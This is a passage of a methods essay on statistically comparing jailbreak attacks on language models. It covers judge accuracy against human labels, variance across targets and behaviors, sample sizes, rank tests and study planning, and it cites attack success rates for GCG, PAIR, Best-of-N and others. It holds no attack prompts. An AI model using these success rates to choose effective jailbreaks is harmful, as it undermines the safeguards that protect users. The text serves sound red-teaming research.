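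The rubric's order may be wrong, because nobody has validated this version of the judge on these attacks. The persuasion attack, which ranks first, uses the judge's model, Qwen3-30B, to write its prompts, so the judge might favor responses to them. PAIR uses the same model to guide its search but ranks sixth, which suggests that sharing a model doesn't guarantee a high score. The attacks also had different budgets, and the classifier scored only responses that another model had selected. The table can't establish which attack is best, but it shows that keyword matching and the rubric measure different things.

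### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with human labels. Its researchers ran five attacks, counting plain requests sampled repeatedly as one of them, on four open models. An automatic judge picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people labeled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. (The text attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, and gives the total as 6,442 in one place.)

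The study then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these responses and found that they often did little better than chance. They might do better on the full set of responses, because people labeled only what the first judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge can recognize. But errors on flagged responses are especially harmful to a ranking, because those responses determine the ASR.

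The study corrected for false positives by multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one case, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N can try up to 10,000 altered copies of a request, so it has many chances to get a response that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

The correction can't add successes that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the responses the judge rejected. It also treats a behavior with one flagged response like a behavior with ten. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, a behavior with ten flagged responses has a 92% chance of at least one real success. Best-of-N's fall to last place might therefore be partly an artifact of the correction. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per behavior instead of stopping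 at the first.

Several judges aren't a reliable substitute for human labels, because on some behaviors the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Labeling a random sample of both accepted and rejected responses by hand for each attack would be more useful, because it would show whether the judge's errors differ enough between attacks to change their ranking.

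## Tests and sample sizes that support a claim

A claim about only the results in the table needs no statistical test. A claim about new behaviors or new targets needs a test that treats the tested behaviors or targets, respectively, as a sample. The choice of test for these claims depends on what counts as one observation.

| Claim | One observation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Table claim | – | None |
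| New behaviors, one target | A behavior | McNemar test |
| New behaviors, several fixed targets | A behavior, averaged over the targets | Paired t-test or behavior bootstrap |
| New targets | A target, with allowance for the choice of behaviors | A test over targets, or a model with both factors random |

The paired t-test needs one number per observation. To compare two attacks over Fair-ASR's five fixed targets, average attack A's verdict minus attack B's over the targets for each behavior, which leaves 200 differences. Then divide their mean by its standard error:

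$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 200 behaviors, a value beyond ±1.97 is significant at the 5% level, compared with ±2.78 for five targets.

Neuhof and Benjamini also ran this test on MMLU with the 100 phrasings of the prompt as the observations. The models' ranks were about as certain as when each answer was a separate observation, because the gaps between models' scores varied much less across phrasings than across subjects. The data therefore supported a precise ranking for new phrasings and a less precise one for new subjects.

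### The variance of a lead

The earlier formula for the variance of a lead had a single remainder term. Planning a study requires splitting it in two, because rerunning an attack reduces luck but not real differences in how an attack handles a particular request on a particular target. With $m$ targets, $n$ behaviors and $r$ runs of each combination,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{TB}^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nmr}.$$

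The target and behavior terms are the same as before. The interaction term $\sigma_{TB}^2$ is the variance due to particular combinations of target and behavior, and $\sigma_E^2$ is run noise. The first term again drops out for a claim about new behaviors on fixed targets.

Suppose the four parts are 260, 300, 1,800 and 900 square points. These numbers are invented, but 260 is close to the figure for GCG and AutoDAN, and the other three add up to what one would expect from attacks that disagree on 30% of behaviors. The formula then gives these standard errors:

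| Targets | Behaviors | Runs | Verdicts per attack | Standard error, new behaviors | Standard error, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

With five targets, the standard error for new targets would be 7.2 points even with an infinite list of behaviors. Spreading the original 1,000 verdicts over 20 targets lowers it to 4.7 points without requiring more attack runs, but makes the claim about new behaviors less precise.

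Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the same limit in terms of correlation. If $k$ measurements each have variance $V$ and share a fixed choice that gives them a correlation of $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V,$$

which never falls below $\rho V$. They tested this by training models up to 100 times with settings tuned only once. When they changed only the random starting parameters between runs, the average was at best about as precise as two fully independent runs. Changing every other source of chance as well helped much more, at no additional computing cost.

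Red teaming studies also hold implementation details fixed. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the chat template, the numerical precision and the filter for special tokens. Every version used a system prompt, yet the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. A study that uses only one implementation can't measure this variance, however many behaviors or targets it includes.

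### Planning with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, is a method for estimating these parts and then choosing a design. First, a G-study crosses every factor in a small pilot to estimate how much variance each one causes. Then a D-study puts those estimates into the formula with different counts, as in the table above.

With a complete table of results, the sources of variance can be separated mostly by subtraction. GCG's lead over AutoDAN has a variance of 269 square points across 19 targets. If the two attacks disagree on 30% of behaviors, sampling 400 behaviors would account for only about 7.5 square points of that, so nearly all the variance reflects real differences between targets.

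Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which three language models grade 120 texts using four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs of a single model and version agreed closely, with a coefficient of about 0.93. But the reliability of one grade was only 0.74 when the model and version could change. Five runs of the same setup raised it to 0.78, while four grades from two models and two versions raised it to 0.88.

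The method is weakest when the pilot is small. With only three models, Kishore's 95% interval for the variance due to models ran from 0.02 to 4.14. A red teaming pilot with three targets would estimate the variance due to targets, which matters most, about as imprecisely.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges caused 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the wording of the judging instructions caused less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would cut it by only 5% more.

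These percentages don't apply directly to a ranking of attacks, because a judge who is equally strict with every attack distorts the average safety score but doesn't change the order of the attacks. In generalizability theory, only interactions, such as a judge being stricter with one attack than with the others, count as errors in a ranking. A pilot for a ranking therefore needs at least two attacks and an analysis of the difference between them.

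### How many behaviors

A study has 80% power if a real lead of the planned size would be significant in 80% of repetitions. At the 5% level, this requires a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors, because the observed lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors and will fall up to 0.84 below the true one in 30% of repetitions. If $\psi$ is the share of discordant behaviors and $\delta$ is the true lead, both as fractions, the standard error on one target is $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

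$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

| True lead | Discordant behaviors | Behaviors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% | about 230 |
| 5 points | 20% | about 620 |
| 2 points | 15% | about 2,900 |

The exact McNemar test needs slightly more behaviors. Most red teaming benchmarks have fewer than even the first row requires. At 30% discordance, a benchmark with 200 behaviors can reliably detect a lead of 10.6 points, and one with 100 behaviors can reliably detect a lead of 14.8 points.

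The discordant share, meaning the share of behaviors on which exactly one of the two methods succeeds, has to come from a pilot or from published verdicts on each behavior, because the methods' total success rates leave it too uncertain. On Llama 3.1 8B, where Best-of-N leads TAP by 4.5 points, the totals are compatible with a discordant share anywhere from 4.5% to 12.5%. If the true lead is 4.5 points, confirming it could take about 170 behaviors at the low end of that range or about 480 at the high end.

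The lead in the formula should be the smallest that would matter in practice. Using the lead from an earlier table is risky because the winner's curse makes published leads too large on average. If the true lead is half the planned one, the study needs about four times as many behaviors.

Claims that a defense withstood every attack need a different calculation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test with no harmful responses shifts the odds from a harm rate of $p$ toward a rate half as high. A tenfold shift takes about $4.6/p$ independent prompts, which is 460 for a rate of 1% and 4,600 for a rate of 0.1%. DeepInception's 200 failures on gpt-oss-120b would shift the odds from a rate of 1% toward 0.5% by a factor of only 2.7.

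Kaur also points out that an attack is informative about a model's safety only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. ReNeLLM is a strong attack, but it succeeds on 97% to 99.5% of behaviors against all five Fair-ASR targets, so its results barely help to rank them.

### How many targets

The same reasoning applies to targets. If an attack's lead has a standard deviation of $s$ points between targets, the number needed to detect an average lead of $\delta$ points is

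$$m \approx \frac{7.85\,s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With the standard deviation of 16.4 points for GCG and AutoDAN, the formula gives about 21 targets for a 10-point lead and 85 for a 5-point lead. The t-test's wider margins add about two targets to each figure. The formula assumes there are enough behaviors that their contribution is negligible.

The number of targets needed varies widely between pairs of attacks. For TAP and PAIR in HarmBench, the standard deviation is 5.2 points, so around ten targets would be enough to support a 5-point lead. For Best-of-N and TAP in Fair-ASR, the standard deviation is about 31 points, and supporting the same lead would take about 300 targets.

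There may not be 300 independent language models, and HarmBench's 19 complete targets come from 12 families. When two attacks work very differently, researchers therefore usually can't show that one is a few points better on models in general. They can still make a precise claim about named models, or look for a large lead.

### Counting wins across targets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is an influential guide to comparing classifiers. Its tables have one row per data set and one column per classifier, and the sample size is the number of data sets, however many examples each contains. In a red teaming table, the sample size is likewise the number of targets.

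The sign test counts only wins. If two attacks are equally good, each target is like a coin toss, so the p-value for winning on all $m$ targets is $2/2^m$. With five targets this is 0.0625, so no result on five targets can reach the 5% level in a two-sided test. (Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant, probably because it uses an approximation meant for larger samples.) ReNeLLM has the highest ASR on every Fair-ASR target, but this isn't enough to reach significance. Winning on all of six targets would be enough, with a p-value of 0.03.

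For comparing two methods, Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for which leads are larger. It ranks the targets by the size of the lead, ignoring direction, and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. With five targets, its smallest possible p-value is also 0.0625.

A t-test can give a lower p-value. ReNeLLM leads PAIR by 19.5, 25.0, 58.5, 66.5 and 20.0 points, which gives $t = 3.7$ and a p-value of 0.02. But the test assumes the leads are normally distributed, and Demšar notes that this can't be checked with so small a sample. These leads look clustered, since the two large ones are both on gpt-oss models.

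A count of wins and losses across targets should include all of them, even where the difference is small. Researchers sometimes count only the significant differences because the other wins could be luck. Demšar gives the example of program A beating program B on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Luck is very unlikely to explain that many wins in a row, even though it could explain any one of them.

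### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

When a table has many attacks, the Friedman test checks whether they differ at all. It uses the mean rank $\bar r_a$ of each of the $k$ attacks over the targets. If the attacks were equally good, all the mean ranks would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The test statistic measures how far they spread:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12m}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_a \bar r_a^{\,2} - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

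For the five HarmBench attacks, the statistic is about 19, with a p-value below 0.001. This shows that at least one attack differs from the others but doesn't identify which.

The Nemenyi test is the usual follow-up. It treats two attacks as different if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6m}},$$

where $q$ is a constant that grows with the number of attacks to allow for the number of pairs. It is 2.73 for five attacks, which makes the critical difference 1.40. PAIR is therefore significantly worse than GCG, AutoDAN and TAP-Transfer, and no other pair can be separated.

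The Nemenyi test doesn't find a significant difference between TAP and PAIR, whose mean ranks are 0.90 apart, even though TAP's average lead in ASR is more than four times its standard error. This is because the test doesn't account for the size of the leads and applies the same threshold to every pair of methods, however consistent the difference between them is.

The critical difference becomes very large in tables with many methods and few targets. It is about 5.3 ranks for all 16 columns of HarmBench on 19 targets. For Fair-ASR's 11 attacks on five targets, it is 6.8 ranks out of a largest possible gap of ten. The test could therefore not separate ReNeLLM (mean rank 1) from PAIR (mean rank 6.8), although ReNeLLM's ASR is 38 points higher on average.

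According to *MARS* (2026), the Nemenyi test is conservative and often misses real differences when there are few data sets. García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) replaced the Nemenyi test with a Wilcoxon test for each pair and a correction for the number of tests. Pairwise Wilcoxon tests are also a better choice for comparing attacks because, unlike a gap in mean rank, the p-value for each pair depends only on the results of those two attacks.

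### Correcting for many comparisons

Eleven attacks make 55 pairs. If all 11 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 2.75 false winners on average. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false winner at 5% or less:

1. Sort the 55 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/55, or 0.0009. If it is lower, that difference is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/54, then 0.05/53, and so on.
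4. Stop at the first p-value that is too high. That difference and all the remaining ones are not significant.

The correction makes small samples even less useful. To pass the first step with a sign test, an attack would have to outperform the other attack on 12 out of 12 targets. At the same threshold, a study with one target would need about 500 behaviors instead of 230 to detect a 10-point lead with 30% discordance.

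Testing fewer pairs reduces the number of behaviors needed. A paper that compares one new attack with ten others makes only ten comparisons, so the first threshold is 0.005 and detecting the same lead takes about 390 behaviors.

Demšar gives an example with four versions of a program on 14 data sets. The Friedman test detected a difference, but the Nemenyi test could not separate any pair at the 5% level. A test that compared only the original with each of the three modified versions did detect that one modified version was better. Researchers have to choose such comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the most promising pairs afterward amounts to testing them all.

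### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects logistic regression can analyze every verdict at once instead of averaging over behaviors or targets first. For attack $a$, target $t$ and behavior $b$, one version is

$$\log\frac{p_{atb}}{1-p_{atb}} = \mu_a + T_t + B_b + (aT)_{at} + (aB)_{ab} + (TB)_{tb},$$

where $p_{atb}$ is the probability of success. Each attack has its own fixed value $\mu_a$, and the other terms are random draws for targets, behaviors and their combinations. The term $(aT)_{at}$ lets each attack do unusually well or badly on a target. Leaving it out would treat the lead as the same on every target apart from noise, and the resulting intervals would be far too narrow for a claim about new targets.

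The model handles incomplete tables, which t-tests and the Friedman test do not. Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated grades at random and found that the estimated variances barely changed. HarmBench's results are not missing at random, since GCG has none on closed models. Using the model there would in effect mean assuming that GCG's advantage or disadvantage on closed models resembles the one on open models, and the data can't confirm that.

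Using log odds also changes what the ranking measures. A rise in ASR from 1% to 10% adds 2.4 to the log odds, while a rise from 60% to 69% adds only 0.4, so an attack that does well on resistant targets can move up the ranking. Ranking attacks by average ASR requires first converting the fitted model's predictions back to success rates.

With few targets, the model has no more information about the spread between them than a t-test does.

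### When two attacks seem equal

A high p-value doesn't show that two attacks are equally good. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, argue for abandoning significance tests, partly for this reason. They also argue that no two methods are exactly equal, so enough data will make even a trivial difference significant. In one of their comparisons, two programs differed by less than one point of accuracy, and the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 results to 0.048 with 100.

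One paper recommends setting a region of practical equivalence, such as one point either way, and using Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the difference between two programs lies inside, above or below it. The paper applies this to 540 comparisons. The ordinary test found no significant difference in 341 of them. In 74 of those, the Bayesian analysis gave a probability above 95% that the two programs were practically equivalent, and in the other 267 it reached no decision.

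Most of this benefit comes from the region, not the Bayesian calculation. Benavoli and colleagues chose their assumptions so that the calculation uses the same distribution as an ordinary t-test. Researchers who prefer conventional methods can declare a practical tie when the 90% interval for the lead fits inside the region.

Showing that two attacks are tied takes as much data as showing that they differ. If two equally good attacks have different outcomes on 20% of 200 behaviors, the 90% interval for the lead extends about 5.2 points either way. Even with an observed lead of zero, that interval is too wide to show a tie to within five points. Doing so with 80% power would take about 690 behaviors.

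Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage when there are few targets. It is hard to estimate from five targets how much a method's lead varies between them, but a Bayesian model can start from a plausible range suggested by other tables. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that analyzes two classifiers on many data sets together and gives the probability that they are practically tied. With only five targets, the model's result would depend heavily on the starting assumption, so a paper would need to report the result under several assumptions.

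Bouthillier and colleagues measure the size of a difference by how often one method beats the other when both are rerun with new random choices. They count the difference as established if the interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. The 75% threshold comes from tasks such as image classification, so there is no special reason to use it for attacks. But the share of targets on which an attack wins is easy to report and can help readers interpret an average. For example, CodeAttack beats CipherChat on three of five targets, which is weak evidence that it is the better attack.

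### A plan for one study

Suppose a team has invented an attack and wants to claim that it beats four published attacks on chat models in general, when each attack may draw up to 30 responses per behavior. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the four comparisons, the judge and the smallest lead that matters, here 10 points.
2. Run a pilot on 40 behaviors and six targets from different developers, with two runs of each attack. The team can use these behaviors to tune its attack, but must leave them out of the final test.
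3. Estimate the variance parts. Suppose they are 100 for targets, 300 for behaviors, 1,800 for the interaction and 900 for run noise.
4. Choose a design. Holm's first threshold for four comparisons is 0.0125, so with about 20 targets the true lead has to be 3.6 standard errors. Twenty targets, 200 behaviors and one run give a standard error of 2.7 points, which is just enough.
5. Run all five attacks and the plain request on every combination, with the same limit of 30 responses.
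6. Check the judge against human labels for a random sample of accepted and rejected responses from each attack.

A pilot with six targets gives only a rough estimate of the spread between targets. If the estimated standard deviation is 10 points, its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 25. The team should therefore compare the estimate with published results for similar pairs and add targets if the published spread is larger.

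Using 20 targets matters more than the total amount of data. With five targets and 800 behaviors, the team would collect the same 4,000 verdicts per attack, but the standard error would be 4.6 points.

Suppose the final results confirm the variance parts and the new attack leads its four rivals by 12, 9, 6 and 1 points:

| Lead | p over targets | Holm threshold | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
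| 12 points | 0.0003 | 0.0125 | Better on new models of this kind |
| 9 points | 0.003 | 0.017 | Better on new models of this kind |
| 6 points | 0.04 | 0.025 | Better on these 20 models |
| 1 point | 0.7 | 0.05 | Practically tied on these 20 models |

The 6-point lead fails the corrected test over targets, but its standard error is only 1.5 points when the 20 models are fixed, so it would very probably hold for new behaviors. The last row assumes the team had set five points as its region of equivalence. The 90% interval fits inside that region for new behaviors but not for new targets. A paper that reported only that the new attack ranked first of five would omit these distinctions.

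### What to publish

Readers can check most of these calculations, or redo them for a different claim, if a paper includes:

- one record for every attack, target, behavior and run, with the verdict and the number of the first successful response
- the list of behaviors, how the researchers chose it, and which requests are closely related
- the exact model versions, system prompts, chat templates and numerical precision
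- the planned comparisons, the smallest lead that matters and the sample-size calculation, all dated before the final run
- each lead with one interval for new behaviors and another for new targets
- rank intervals next to the ranking, as Xu and colleagues recommend for leaderboards
- the judge's instructions and its error rates for each attack, measured against human labels.
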